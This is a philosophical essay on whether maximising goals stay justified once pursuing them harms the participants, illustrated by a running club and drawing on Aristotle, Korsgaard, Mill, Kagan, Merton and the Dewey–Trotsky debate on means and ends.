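# Maximising Goals, the Purposes They Serve, and Harm to the People Who Pursue Them

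## The question and its terms

People and organisations often pursue goals of the form "as much as possible", such as the most money, points, output or good done. Somebody usually had a reason for setting such a goal, but pursuing it sometimes harms the people who work towards it. Philosophers since Aristotle have made arguments that bear on whether the goal still justifies anything once it harms them. Some of these arguments are about what goals are for and what becomes of a goal that no longer serves its purpose. Others are about what people may do to one another, or to themselves, even in a good cause.

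An invented example helps keep them apart. Some unfit colleagues form a running club to improve their health. After a few months they want something to aim at, so they decide to run as many kilometres as possible between them and post the total each Friday. For a while, people who would have stayed at home in the rain go out and get fitter. Then one member develops shin pain, another runs on a sore Achilles tendon until she has trouble with stairs, and a third breaks a bone in his foot. The Friday total still goes up, because the others run further to cover for the injured.

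The kilometres are the club's *goal*, the result that the members aim at. Health is the *purpose*, which is what reaching or pursuing the goal is for. *Means* are whatever the members do to reach the goal, such as training on tired legs. (The kilometres are also a means to health, but the members look at them when deciding whether to go out on a Tuesday night.) The club has an *open-ended maximising goal*, a goal of getting as much of something as possible, with no amount that counts as enough. Unlike a club that aims at a fixed weekly distance, it can never reach its goal and stop, even though beyond some distance each further kilometre harms the members more through injury than it helps them through fitness. The *participants* are the people whose efforts go towards the goal, here the runners. A pedestrian whom a runner knocks over is an outsider.

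Philosophers disagree about what *harm* is. On one account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off without it; on another, it harms her if it causes her to be in a bad state. Johansson and Risberg argue in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that both accounts give wrong answers in some cases. They return to the plainer idea that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely. In one of their cases, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He ends up no worse than he was before the drug, but she has still harmed him, because he was on his way to full health. Heavy training harms a runner in the same way if it stops her health from improving when it would have kept improving under gentler training.

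Johansson and Risberg also distinguish harm in some respect from harm overall. A painful operation that gives the patient many better years is harmful in one respect but beneficial overall. Most exercise is a mild case of this, so sore legs are not a good reason to quit a running club. The argument below concerns overall harm.

*Justification* has a loose sense and a strict one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes motivating reasons, which a person takes to favour her action and which guide her in acting, from normative reasons, which really do favour it, roughly as a well-informed and impartial observer would judge. A member who goes out on a sprained ankle because the total is down has a motivating reason. Justifying her action in the strict sense means giving a normative reason for it that is good enough to stand up against the reasons for staying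 at home.

Adopting a goal does not in itself give someone a reason to pursue it. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal. Raz allows that a person who has a goal and ignores the means to it is irrational in a way, whatever the goal is worth. So if the members say they will run as far as they can and then stay in bed, their thinking has gone wrong. But they could fix it by dropping the goal, so consistency does not require them to run.

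### The argument from purpose

The case against running on can be set out in three premises and a conclusion.

1. Only its purpose justifies the goal.
2. The purpose is the participants' own good.
3. Pursuing the goal further sets that good back on balance.
4. So the goal no longer justifies pursuing it further.

The step to the conclusion relies on the principle that if something is worth doing only for the sake of something else, it is worth doing only while it serves that other thing. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) gives the example of Kate, who wants to become a surgeon only for the prestige. If she stops wanting prestige, she no longer has grounds for becoming a surgeon. The runners, by contrast, want to be healthy as much as they ever did, but running no longer serves that end. Raz's version of the principle covers their case too, since it says that there is reason to pursue a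 plan only as long as it has a reasonable chance of achieving its purpose. Suppose that someone has reason to visit a grandmother on Easter Island today, and therefore has reason to buy a plane ticket. If a strike has stopped the flights, he still has reason to visit her but no longer has reason to buy the ticket. Likewise, the injured runner still has every reason to be healthy, and because of that has no reason to run the next ten kilometres.

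The conclusion is only that adding to the total is no longer a good enough reason for the members to run further. It does not follow that running is bad, or that they were wrong to count kilometres in their first year, when counting got them out of the house. They remain free to run less, or to take up something easier on the joints.

A critic can reject any of the premises. Rejecting premise 1 means rejecting the word "only" in it. Schmidtz imagines waking up and wanting to go for a two-mile run. He might want it for the sake of being out running, or as a means to health. Or he might want some aerobic exercise, in which case the run is not exactly a means to the exercise, since running two miles *is* getting exercise. More than one of these can be true of the same run. So the critic can say that the members now care about distance for its own sake, whatever brought them to the club, and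 that they therefore still have their reason to run even if it damages their health.

Pointing out that the club began for the sake of health does not answer this critic. Schmidtz separates the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it afterwards, and the two can differ. A person may cultivate a love of writing because it will help in getting an academic job, and still want to write after retiring. The members now pursue distance for its own sake, but that is a fact about what moves them, and Raz's murderer is a warning against inferring reasons from motives. The critic also has to show that running very far has *final value*, the value that something has as an end, and enough of it to be worth a broken foot, as some runners would say it does.

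A critic can accept the argument's structure but dispute the facts in premise 3. Perhaps the injuries will heal in a month and the fitness will last for years, as with the painful operation. If that is true, it is a good reply. A common but worse reply is that the members would be even less healthy if they had never joined. That compares joining the club with never joining, whereas premise 3 compares going further with stopping now.

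Premise 3 also leaves unclear whose good is at stake. Suppose most members are thriving and two are getting hurt. If the purpose was the health of the members taken together, their total health may still be rising, in which case premise 3 is false. If the purpose was the health of each member, the goal has already failed the two who are hurt, and the others' gains do not make up for it. The founders of a real club would probably never have said which they meant, but the difference is large, because on the first reading the club can serve its purpose by wearing out a few of its members.

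Someone could also grant the three premises for a particular evening's run and still reject the conclusion. Simple goals are useful because people do not reconsider them every time. A runner who weighed the benefit against the harm on every wet evening would seldom leave the house, so the club may do better by sticking to its goal even when a given run does harm. This objection is reasonable, but the argument still stands if we compare the harm and benefit of keeping the goal as a standing policy. Premise 3 is not yet true of the policy while it still does the members more good than harm. If the policy itself keeps injuring them, its usefulness in the first year does not justify keeping it.

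### Three kinds of purpose

Premise 2 limits the argument's scope the most. If a sponsor paid a children's hospital for every kilometre the club ran, and the members ran for the sake of the hospital, their goal, distances and injuries would stay the same, but their purpose would now be the good of other people. A broken foot would not defeat that purpose, because the hospital would get more money as long as the total rose.

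The injuries still matter somewhat to this purpose. Injured runners stop running, so a club that cares only about the hospital has a reason to keep them fit. But this protects the runners only weakly, since an injury then matters only for the kilometres lost, and not at all if a fresh volunteer is waiting to take the injured runner's place. Anyone who thinks the injury matters more than that has to argue on other grounds, for example that the harm to the runners is too great for what the hospital gains, or that the club wrongs them by driving them on, however much the hospital gains.

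A purpose may also be something that people value apart from anyone's welfare, such as knowledge. The club might run to find out how far the human body can go, and its members might think this worth knowing whether or not it improves anyone's life. Wolf (2010), in *Good-for-nothings*, defends the idea that some things are good in this way. Her main example is Gerrit Dou, a seventeenth-century Dutch painter. If Dou had become a chemist, the people who bought and studied his work would have learned as much from other paintings and enjoyed them as much, and perhaps nobody would have been worse off. His paintings are very good nonetheless. Wolf does not deny that people benefit from looking at them, but she claims that this benefit is not what makes them good. She thinks that at least part of the value of philosophy, history and science is of the same kind.

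Wolf offers no general theory to support this, and she says the dominant view in contemporary philosophy is the contrary one, that nothing can be good unless it is good for someone. If that view is right, knowledge is a purpose only because somebody is better off for having it, and a club that runs for knowledge is really running for its own members or for other people. If Wolf is right, no one has to benefit from what the club finds out, and the runners' injuries may not affect the club's purpose, much as in the hospital case.

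Many goals have more than one purpose. The sponsored runners may well be running for their own health too. In that case the injuries remove the health justification, and the members have to ask whether the hospital's gain alone justifies the running.

Harm to participants can therefore count against a goal in two ways. It can defeat the purpose that made the goal worth having, as happens in the original club and as the four-step argument describes. It can also wrong the person harmed even though the purpose is served, as an injured runner might complain of the sponsored club. These objections need separate arguments, although a club can be guilty of both at once, for instance if a captain in the original club shames a member into running on a bad ankle.

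### Results and limits

Moral theories disagree about whether an act that serves its purpose well can still wrong someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that the moral rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either the act's own or those of something related to it, such as a general rule. In the classic maximising form, an act is right only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad than anything else the person could have done. The good can include more than happiness; the philosopher G. E. Moore also counted beauty and knowledge.

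*Deontology* judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. In its most familiar forms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are wrong no matter how good their results. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. Consequentialism seems to require the killing if nothing else is at stake, but deontologists forbid it.

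Consequentialists and deontologists can both accept the argument about the original club without giving up their theories. The extra running there leaves the members worse off and benefits nobody else, so a consequentialist has no benefit to weigh against the harm, and a deontologist has no reason to defend the extra running.

Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about the sponsored club. A consequentialist counts the runners' injuries in full, alongside the children's treatment, and approves of the running if the balance is better than any alternative would give. The children may outnumber the runners, but that is not enough, since a few people can lose more than many people gain. A deontologist may hold that certain ways of getting people to run more kilometres, such as lying to them about the risk, are wrong however much money is raised. Such a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit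 of a goal is called a *side constraint*. Deontologists typically recognise permissions as well as prohibitions, so they can also say that a runner is free to go home and rest her ankle, even if one more lap would do more good.

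## How a goal takes its worth from what it is for

The argument against running on began with the premise that a goal is justified only by its purpose. Aristotle gives an early version of this idea in *The Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at ships and war at victory, and that some arts serve others. Bridle-makers work for riders, and riders in an army work for the general. Aristotle concludes that people always have more reason to want the end of the higher art than the ends of the arts under it, because they pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher one.

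A bridle-maker therefore has to ask the riders how many bridles to make, since that depends on how many horses they have. They will also send back a bridle that cuts the horse's mouth, however many more like it he can make. Similarly, how many kilometres are worth running in the running club depends on what they do for the members' health.

This explains how a purpose can give a goal worth, but it does not show that a goal gets its worth only from its purpose. A bridle can be beautiful, and its maker may love the work. Perhaps a goal can likewise have some worth apart from its purpose.

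### Valuing a thing as an end

Philosophers have often divided value into intrinsic and instrumental, as if anything good that is not a means had to be good in itself. Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argues that this treats two distinctions as one. One is between valuing a thing as an end, for its own sake, and valuing it as a means. The other is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Where a thing falls in one distinction does not settle where it falls in the other, so there are four combinations.

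| | It has its value in itself | It gets its value from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone values it as an end** | A friend one loves for her own sake | A gorgeously enamelled frying pan |
| **Someone values it as a means** | A person whom a schemer uses for his plans | A train ticket |

The frying pan example is Korsgaard's. The schemer example comes from Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) and depends on Langton's assumption that people have value in themselves.

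Korsgaard also discusses a mink coat. People who want one would not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, so they do not want it merely to keep warm. But if human beings did not mind the cold, nobody would have thought about coats. Korsgaard concludes that people can value such things for their own sakes on condition that they are useful. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, adds that usefulness is only one possible condition, and that rarity or historical significance could be others.

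A thing can therefore have *conditional value*, value that it has only while some further condition holds, even when people want it for its own sake. If its value comes from something else, that value still depends on its source. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, for example, but on Langton's reading Kant held that it is good only in someone who deserves it, and that the contentment of a prosperous villain is therefore not good at all.

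Langton amends Korsgaard's scheme by treating usefulness as a way things *have* value, as well as a way people value them. Penicillin, for example, was useful for thousands of years before anyone knew about it. Similarly, whether running still does the club's members any good depends on their hearts and tendons, however fond of running they become.

Langton's miser, who foolishly values money for its own sake, belongs in the same cell of the table as the person with the handsome frying pan, because both value as an end something that gets its value from elsewhere. The scheme therefore leaves open which of the two the members resemble, now that they have come to care about kilometres for their own sake.

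### How reasons pass from an end to a means

Korsgaard (1986) writes in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value* that the means are good if the end is good. In terms of reasons, if there is reason to bring about an end, there is some reason to do whatever would help bring it about. This derived reason is usually weaker than the original. On the simplest reckoning, a treatment with a one-in-ten chance of curing an illness has about a tenth of the support that a certain cure would have. Its cost and side effects count against it, and so does any other treatment that would work as well. Because all of this depends on the circumstances at the time, a good reason to run last spring may not be a good reason now.

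It also matters whose end the goal serves. Piper's *The Problem of Moral Justification* uses the example of giving one's money away. Someone who wants to end famine has a reason to do it, but someone who cares more about expensive tastes may not even recognise the case for giving as an argument. Similarly, a member who joined the running club for the conversation may be unmoved to hear that the running no longer improves anyone's health. That affects what will persuade her, but in the strict sense of justification, her health gives her reasons whether or not she is thinking about it.

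An end may itself be good only because it serves a further end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need, which is good because it meets their needs, which is good because it pleases them, and so on until we can only say that something just is good. (John Dewey doubted that any end is permanently final, since what is an end in one situation is a means in another.) Health may also depend on a further end. Korsgaard remarks that being healthy is pointless for someone who is going to sleep forever. People want health partly so that they can do things, which might include running. A member could therefore say that she stays healthy in order to run, rather than the other way round. Even then, a broken foot would be a reason to stop, because continuing to run on it would leave her unable to run.

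A means can lose the support of its end in several ways, one of which is that it stops working. For example, one member's doctor tells him that his remaining health trouble comes from his diet and that more running will not help. He doesn't regret the kilometres he has already run, but his health no longer gives him a reason to add to them.

A better means may appear. If the town opens a swimming pool, swimming would make the members just as fit with fewer injuries. Running would still work, so they have a reason to run, but they now have more reason to swim. Running may still be better for a member who hates chlorine and would give up swimming after a week.

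Or the members may already have what they wanted. Korsgaard, explaining Aristotle, asks what would happen if the only good life were a doctor's and the doctors made everyone healthy. There would be nothing left to live for, so doctoring must be for the sake of some other kind of life. Fitness is a little different from a cure because people lose it when they stop exercising, so members who are fit still have reason to run enough to stay fit. But health gives them no reason to run further than they did last week, and this undercuts the goal of running as far as possible even if no one has been hurt.

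Lastly, running may damage the health it was meant to benefit. The purpose then counts against the goal, which is worse for the goal than if the purpose merely stopped supporting it. A member wastes an evening if she goes out when running no longer helps her health, but if she has a stress fracture, her health is a reason to stay at home.

### When a means becomes an end

All this assumes that the goal is still only a means. The strongest objection to the first premise is that people who first want something as a means often come to want it for its own sake, and that they are not always wrong to do so.

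John Stuart Mill gives the classic account of how this happens in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wants to show that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end, so he has to explain why they also desire money, fame and virtue. He grants that money is worth no more than what it will buy. But people who have long associated it with the pleasures it brings often come to want it for itself, and may want to have it more than to spend it. Mill answers that money has then become part of what these people count as their happiness, and is no longer just a means to it. Having it makes them happy, and failing to get it makes them miserable. He thinks virtue can become part of someone's happiness in the same way.

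This is a serious challenge in the club's case. If the Friday total has become part of the members' happiness, a week with a good total is to some extent a good week for them, so they can no longer check the total against their own good as if the two were separate.

Mill, however, approves of acquired desires such as the love of money only up to the point where they do more harm than good to the general happiness. He makes an exception for the love of virtue, which he wants people to have as strongly as possible, because he thinks nothing else makes a person such a blessing to others. So on Mill's view, a goal that has become part of someone's happiness must still be judged by its effects, including its effects on the rest of that happiness. A member who is delighted with the total may still lose more happiness from the broken foot than the total gives her.

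Korsgaard, following Aristotle, is harder on the lover of money, who turns the values of things upside down by treating a mere means as an end. Aristotle has a separate complaint, that this kind of money-making has no limit. But Korsgaard doubts that many people really live for money. She suspects they treat it as an outward sign of their talent for business. Similarly, a member may be proud of her own persistence rather than of the Friday total itself, which she uses to show it.

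*Rethinking intrinsic value* (Kagan, 1998) makes a different case for the objection. Mill describes what people come to desire, whereas Kagan asks what is worth valuing, and argues that philosophers should at least allow that a thing's value as an end may depend partly on its usefulness. His best-known example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen was used long ago, but Kagan suggests that because of that use people could reasonably value it for its own sake now, and that the world would be poorer if someone destroyed it. Without that history, the pen would probably have no such value.

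If Kagan is right, a thing's usefulness can be the reason it is worth having as an end, even after the usefulness is over. That seems to be what a critic of the first premise needs. The kilometres got a group of unfit people out of their houses, and perhaps that gave the kilometres a worth that later injuries cannot take away.

But it helps the critic less than it seems to. Valuing Lincoln's pen for its own sake means keeping it safe and perhaps putting it in a museum, not signing as many documents with it as possible. Similarly, the members might well frame the tally sheet from their first year, and they would be right to care if somebody threw it out, but that doesn't give them a reason to make next Friday's number bigger.

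Tucker, in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, argues that the pen has no final value, that is, no value as an end. According to Kagan, the pen has final value because it was useful. But it was useful because what it brought about had value, so its own value depends on the value of something else, which the usual accounts of final value rule out. Tucker thinks the same is true of the mink coat and the frying pans, and that the value people see in such things is sentimental.

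A defender of Korsgaard can reply that a condition of something's value need not explain that value. A concert in January needs a heated hall, but the heating does not make the music good. Similarly, the coat may have to keep out the cold to be worth wanting, even though its beauty is what makes it worth wanting. This reply seems fair for the coat, but it works less well for the pen, since Kagan says that most or all of the pen's value comes from its useful role.

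### Worth or habit

Mill and Kagan both treat the change from means to end as something that can turn out well. In a 1940 essay included in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) describes the same change among officials and treats it as a fault. He explains it as a by-product of something useful. A large office needs officials who follow its rules reliably, so it encourages a strong sense of duty towards them. It makes this feeling stronger than the work needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension also reward caution. In time the officials stop thinking of the rules as serving a purpose, which causes problems when a case comes up that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

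Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. The law required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Balchen had spent part of that time in Antarctica with an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag, and the naturalisation bureau ruled that he had been out of the country.

Merton calls this the displacement of goals. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, a 1938 essay, he had already described groups in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves and people forget the original purposes. Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simplified outside version of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning, is closely related. The mechanism is the same for the runners, although they harm themselves and Merton's officials mostly harm their clients. Members who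 care enough about the total to run in the rain probably care enough to run on a sore tendon.

We then need a way to tell a goal that has gained some worth of its own from one that people pursue out of habit. The goal's origin does not settle the matter, since Schmidtz's academic cultivated a love of writing for the sake of a job and has nothing to be ashamed of. The strength of people's attachment does not settle it either. Tenen (2022) argues in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ* that the difference between valuing a thing for its own sake and valuing it for the sake of something else lies in a person's desires and will. That may well be right about what valuing is, but the miser has those desires and that will too. Although Mill says much in favour of acquired desires, he warns that a habit can outlive the desire it grew from, until people want a thing only because they are used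 to pursuing it. He adds that being the product of habit is no sign that something is good in itself.

In a passage that Korsgaard quotes, Aristotle's test is whether people would still choose something if nothing else came of it. He thinks that honour, pleasure and virtue all pass, although people also choose them for the sake of happiness. Running would pass for some of the runners too. They would still go out if they were told that it did nothing for their health, because they enjoy moving well and being by the canal at six in the morning. Others would be relieved to hear that they could stop, and for them the goal was probably a habit.

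The miser would pass this test, so it is not enough on its own. We must also be able to say what is good about the thing. Korsgaard describes an architect who could build houses just for the money but loves the work because it draws on her taste and engineering skill, and who starts another house as soon as she has finished one. Her love of building is easy to understand, and running has similar attractions. It is harder to see what is attractive about having a bigger number than last Friday, apart from whatever the members enjoy about reaching it together.

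Aristotle's distinction between processes and activities, as Korsgaard explains it, suggests why. Walking to the bank is a process, done for the sake of arriving, while taking a walk is an activity, done for its own sake and complete at every moment. A person taking a walk may choose a place to turn round, but only as a device, and she can go past it or stop short without spoiling the walk. If the members have come to love running, they have a reason to run, but not to run as far as possible. The running is more likely than the maximising goal to have gained a worth of its own.

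Even if the goal has gained some worth of its own, harm to the runners still counts against it, but how it counts depends on what gives the goal that worth. The kilometres may be worth having for their own sake only while they are good for the members, as a frying pan may be worth having for its own sake only while one can cook with it. In that case, the injuries remove that worth along with the health benefit. But somebody may still hang a cracked pan on the wall because it is pretty, and the crack then matters less. Similarly, if running in the hills is worth doing for its beauty or difficulty, a bad knee does not show that it was worthless, though the runner has to weigh the injury against what she gains from running there.

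Caring about kilometres as an end is also different from caring on their behalf. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009), a blog post that builds on Korsgaard, distinguishes having final value from being the thing for whose sake people ultimately have reason to act. A kilometre can't benefit from anything, so even a member who values the total as an end is presumably acting on behalf of somebody, most likely herself and her friends, who are also the people getting injured.

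*Natural History of the Good Selections* (Korsgaard, 2025) would make the connection tighter, because it argues that whatever is good must be good for someone. On that view, the total could have worth only if it were good for someone, and if it is good for the runners, their injuries count against that same good. Wolf denies that whatever is good must be good for someone, which would leave more room for the total to have worth that the injuries do not reduce.

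The first premise is therefore too strong. A goal can have some worth beyond what it gets from its purpose, and a runner who loves the hills may accept a bad knee without making a mistake. But she has to think the running itself is worth the injury, because an increase in her total does not help to justify it.

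## Whether ends can be judged by the means they require

A runner who thinks running in the hills is worth a bad knee is considering the harm involved in pursuing an end when deciding whether to pursue it. But people often settle on an end first and then treat the means as a separate, practical matter. The American philosopher John Dewey thought this was a serious mistake, and in 1938 he accused Leon Trotsky of making it.

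By 1937 Trotsky, who had organised the Red Army after the Russian Revolution, was in exile, and Stalin's government had accused him of grave crimes at the Moscow Trials. Novack (1965) recounts in *Liberal Morality* that Dewey headed the commission that held hearings in Mexico that year and cleared him. But some people appalled by the trials blamed Marxism itself. They argued that Marxists believe the end justifies the means, and that Trotsky would therefore have behaved as Stalin did if he had stayed in power. Trotsky answered them in an essay called *Their Morals and Ours*.

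### The exchange of 1938

Trotsky accepted part of the charge, writing that a means can be justified only by its end, but he added that the end needs to be justified too. From the Marxist point of view, he said, an end is justified if it leads to more human power over nature and to the abolition of some people's power over others. He held that this permits only what really leads to the liberation of mankind.

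Some of the means Trotsky ruled out damage the people in the movement. New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* (2023) quotes him rejecting means that set one part of the working class against another, that try to make the masses happy without their participation, or that teach them to worship leaders. If a movement to free the workers turns them into obedient followers, it harms them in a way that defeats its purpose. But Trotsky also wanted means that would strengthen the workers' spirit of self-sacrifice. A worker's death in the struggle does not defeat its purpose if others go free, even though the dead worker never shares that freedom. The Russian writer Alexander Herzen had already objected to asking people to labour for an end too remote for them to share.

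Dewey (1938), in *Means and Ends*, agreed with Trotsky in rejecting any morality based on conscience or eternal truths, and in holding that only consequences can justify means. He also thought that non-Marxists could accept Trotsky's end. But he objected that Trotsky used the word "end" loosely and did not follow his own principle.

"End" can mean the consequences that an action actually produces, or what Dewey calls an *end-in-view*, the idea of those consequences that guides the action. His examples are a man's idea of the health he hopes for and his idea of a house he is going to build. The builder needs his idea of the house to know where to put the door, so an end-in-view is itself a means. It is a good means only if he formed it with some notion of what his materials will do.

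Dewey's argument against Trotsky then runs roughly as follows.

1. Only the consequences that a means actually produces can justify using it.
2. An end-in-view is an idea of consequences, so holding a noble one does not justify the means, however sincerely someone holds it.
3. To judge what a means will produce, people have to examine it and the alternatives to it, without deciding beforehand which must be right.
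4. Trotsky instead deduces his means, the class struggle, from a supposed law of how societies develop.
5. So Trotsky has not shown that the class struggle is justified, even by his own standard.

The fourth step relies on Trotsky's statements that the morality of the proletariat deduces its rule of conduct from the laws of social development, and that the class struggle is "the law of all laws". Dewey compares him to a physician who deduces the only possible way to become healthy from a law of biology and sees no need to investigate further.

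Dewey allows that class struggle might be the best means to liberation, but somebody has to show that by looking at its results. Even a true law of class struggle would not settle the question, because the struggle could be inevitable and still not end in liberation. People who accept the law also still have to choose among the many ways to carry on the struggle.

A member of the running club could easily make the physician's mistake. She knows that exercise improves health, deduces that more exercise will improve it more, and so doesn't ask about anyone's foot. If someone objects, she can truthfully say that she is doing it for the members' health. But that health is her end-in-view. Only the health that the extra kilometres actually bring about could justify them, and she can learn about that only by asking the members how they are.

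### Novack's reply

Trotsky planned an answer to Dewey but was too busy to write it. Novack, an American Marxist who had been national secretary of the committee for Trotsky's defence, wrote one twenty-seven years later. He accepts that Trotsky deduced his means from the laws of the class struggle, but argues that people had first arrived at those laws by the kind of observation Dewey recommends. The laws are generalisations from a long historical record, he says, and Greek writers such as Thucydides had described conflicts between classes long before Marx explained them.

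Novack gives the example of a lathe operator who knows in advance that a soft bit will not cut hard steel, and who doesn't try a wooden peg to be sure. The same worker also knows roughly what his employer will do if he asks for a raise, because workers and employers have long dealt with each other. That is why workers form unions and go on strike instead of making polite individual requests. If they had to treat every negotiation as a new experiment, they would have no reason to prefer one method to another.

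He also points out that the consequences of a choice appear only after someone has made it. People who judge a means by its consequences must therefore rely on the consequences of similar past choices. Novack thinks Dewey never gives this past experience enough weight and treats every idea as always still being tested, whatever the evidence.

Novack is right that nobody can start from nothing each time. Dewey doesn't quite ask them to, since he says history is relevant to the examination, but he says little about when people may stop examining. Novack's evidence, however, supports much less than Trotsky needed. Machinists have watched many cuts and unions have been through many strikes, but nobody had watched a class struggle through to the liberation of mankind. The record may show that employers resist wage claims and that a strike can overcome their resistance, without showing where the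 struggle as a whole leads.

Experience also supports a rule only within the range it covers. A cutting bit that works well at one speed may overheat and go blunt at a higher one. The club has good evidence from its first year that running a little did the members more good than not running, but this is little evidence about the effects of running four times as far. Members who aim to run as far as possible will sooner or later reach distances that none of them has run before.

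Finally, Novack attributes Dewey's view to his position in society, as a middle-class intellectual caught between capital and labour who naturally preferred compromise. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether the class struggle works.

Another argument about Trotsky better shows what examining a means involves. *Moralists and Sycophants Against Marxism* (Trotsky, 1939) answered some of his other critics and defended the lack of public trials during the Russian civil war, arguing that such trials are possible only under a stable regime and that a civil war is extremely unstable. According to New Politics, the revolutionary writer Victor Serge replied in 1940 that there had been perfect order behind the front, so regular courts could have sat there, in private if necessary, and the accused could have had lawyers. They disagreed about facts that matter a good deal to whether the end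 justified the means. Nobody could settle that disagreement by consulting a law of history or by asking how much Trotsky cared about liberation.

New Politics also criticises Trotsky for refusing to name a single act that revolutionaries must never commit. He said that there could be no ready answers for each separate case. Dewey's method does not supply any absolute prohibitions either. Someone who uses it to examine torture may well decide against it, but only because of the consequences they find. Di Basilio, in *Trotsky's Their Morals and Ours, Revisited*, defends Trotsky on this point by arguing that ends exist to justify means, and that the only alternative is to trust some supposedly infallible source, such as reason or common sense. A believer in side constraints would not accept that these are the only two choices.

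### Burning down houses to roast pigs

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) Dewey went further, arguing that people cannot sensibly judge an end without considering what it takes to reach it. He illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic essay *Upon Roast Pig*, in which people eat their meat raw until Bo-bo, a Chinese swineherd's son, plays with fire and burns down the family cottage with a litter of pigs inside. He touches one of the pigs, burns his fingers, puts them in his mouth to cool them, and becomes the first person to taste crackling. Others learn the secret and start burning down their own houses to roast pigs. They build the houses more and more flimsily, until some people fear for the future of architecture. Eventually a wise man discovers that a pig can be cooked without burning down a house.

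In a story Dewey retells, people roast pork by building houses, shutting pigs inside and setting the houses on fire. He says that if an end had value apart from its means, there would be nothing absurd in this. The people got the roast pork they wanted. Their method looks absurd only when we compare the meal with the house they burned to get it, and with other ways they could have cooked the pork.

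The most obvious lesson is to look for a less destructive means, as Lamb's wise man does. His discovery leaves the end unchanged, and everyone goes on eating pork. But if burning down a house really were the only way to roast a pig, sensible people would give up roast pork, even though it is delicious. The harm done in reaching an end therefore matters when deciding whether to have that end, as well as how to reach it.

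*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of this second kind. A woman on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. She considers jumping it or building a bridge, then finds a log she could lay across. But the log is narrow at one end, she has bad balance, and a fall would injure her seriously. Now that she knows what getting to the lake would involve, it seems less attractive, and she changes her mind about going. There might also be a hungry-looking bear on the far side, which would count against going in the same way, even though it is a consequence of arriving and not part of getting there.

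People tend to overlook this when they set an open-ended maximising goal, because the means usually demand little of them at that point. In the club's first weeks, each further kilometre took a member twenty minutes a week and added some laundry, but later increases led to a tendon injury. If members decide what a kilometre is worth at the start and never reconsider, they are treating the goal as if its value did not depend on the means, and they may end up rather like Lamb's householders, who burned down their houses to roast pigs.

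### Whether anything is good in itself

Dewey thought that this counted against the usual distinction between instrumental and intrinsic value. He regarded the phrase "end in itself" as a contradiction in terms, since nobody can have an end-in-view without some thought of how to reach it. Critics have replied that his arguments do not refute the distinction, and on the whole the critics seem right.

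The pork tastes just as good from the ashes of a house as from an oven, but burning the house affects whether the dinner is worth having. To judge that, people need some idea of what the dinner is worth and, separately, of what the house is worth. Clark, in *A Note on Science and Morality*, makes a similar point about a roast turkey. On his reading, Dewey counts an enjoyment as a value only if it results from intelligent action. So the friend's wife who planned and cooked the turkey gets both an enjoyment and a value from eating it, while a guest who happened to drop in gets only an enjoyment. Clark sees no reason to accept this. The effort put into a dinner is not what makes it good, and some of the best things in life come without any planning.

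Critics have also objected that means and ends do not depend on each other in the same way. People go to the dentist for the sake of their teeth, not the reverse. Some means become part of the end, as bricks become part of a house, and then it is natural to value both together. Other means, such as scaffolding, can be removed without loss once the end is reached. On this criticism, Dewey confuses an end with the plan for reaching it. It makes sense to judge a plan as a whole, including the dentist's drilling, but someone can value the end and still think the plan is a bad one.

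On a milder reading, Dewey can accept most of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that people prize some things directly, without first working out what they are useful for. Whether a quality such as stylishness counts as intrinsic or instrumental depends on how somebody regards it at the time, and a man may like a stylish suit both for itself and because it will impress an employer. On this reading, Dewey still recognises two ways of valuing a thing, much as Korsgaard does, but he denies that valuing something for itself puts it beyond examination.

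This milder claim is enough to make the case against the Friday total, because even a member who values the kilometres as an end has to ask whether they are worth a stress fracture.

### What judges the purpose

The harm done in pursuing an end counts against it only if something besides that end matters. Burning down a house to cook a dinner is foolish because people need somewhere to live, and running on a broken foot is foolish if health matters more than the distance run. But we can then ask why health is worth having. If every goal must be judged by a purpose, and every purpose is somebody's goal, then each purpose must be judged by a further one, without end.

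The traditional way to stop this regress is with a final end that needs no further support. Dewey noticed that Trotsky had one. Trotsky tests other ends by whether they lead to more power over nature and less power of people over one another, and Dewey could find nothing in Trotsky's essay that tests these two in turn. The Anarchist Library's *Our Morals and Theirs* instead concludes that neither Trotsky nor Dewey looked to final ends, quoting Trotsky's remark that in practical life the end and the means "constantly change places". The two readings differ less if that remark was about intermediate ends. For instance, taking power is the end of an uprising and a means to whatever the new government does next.

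Trotsky's final end combines increasing people's power over nature with abolishing the power of some people over others. The abolition could in principle be completed, but power over nature can always increase. Increasing it is therefore an open-ended maximising goal, and it includes no standard for how much is enough or what people may fairly suffer for more. A final end stops the regress, but that doesn't show that the end was well chosen.

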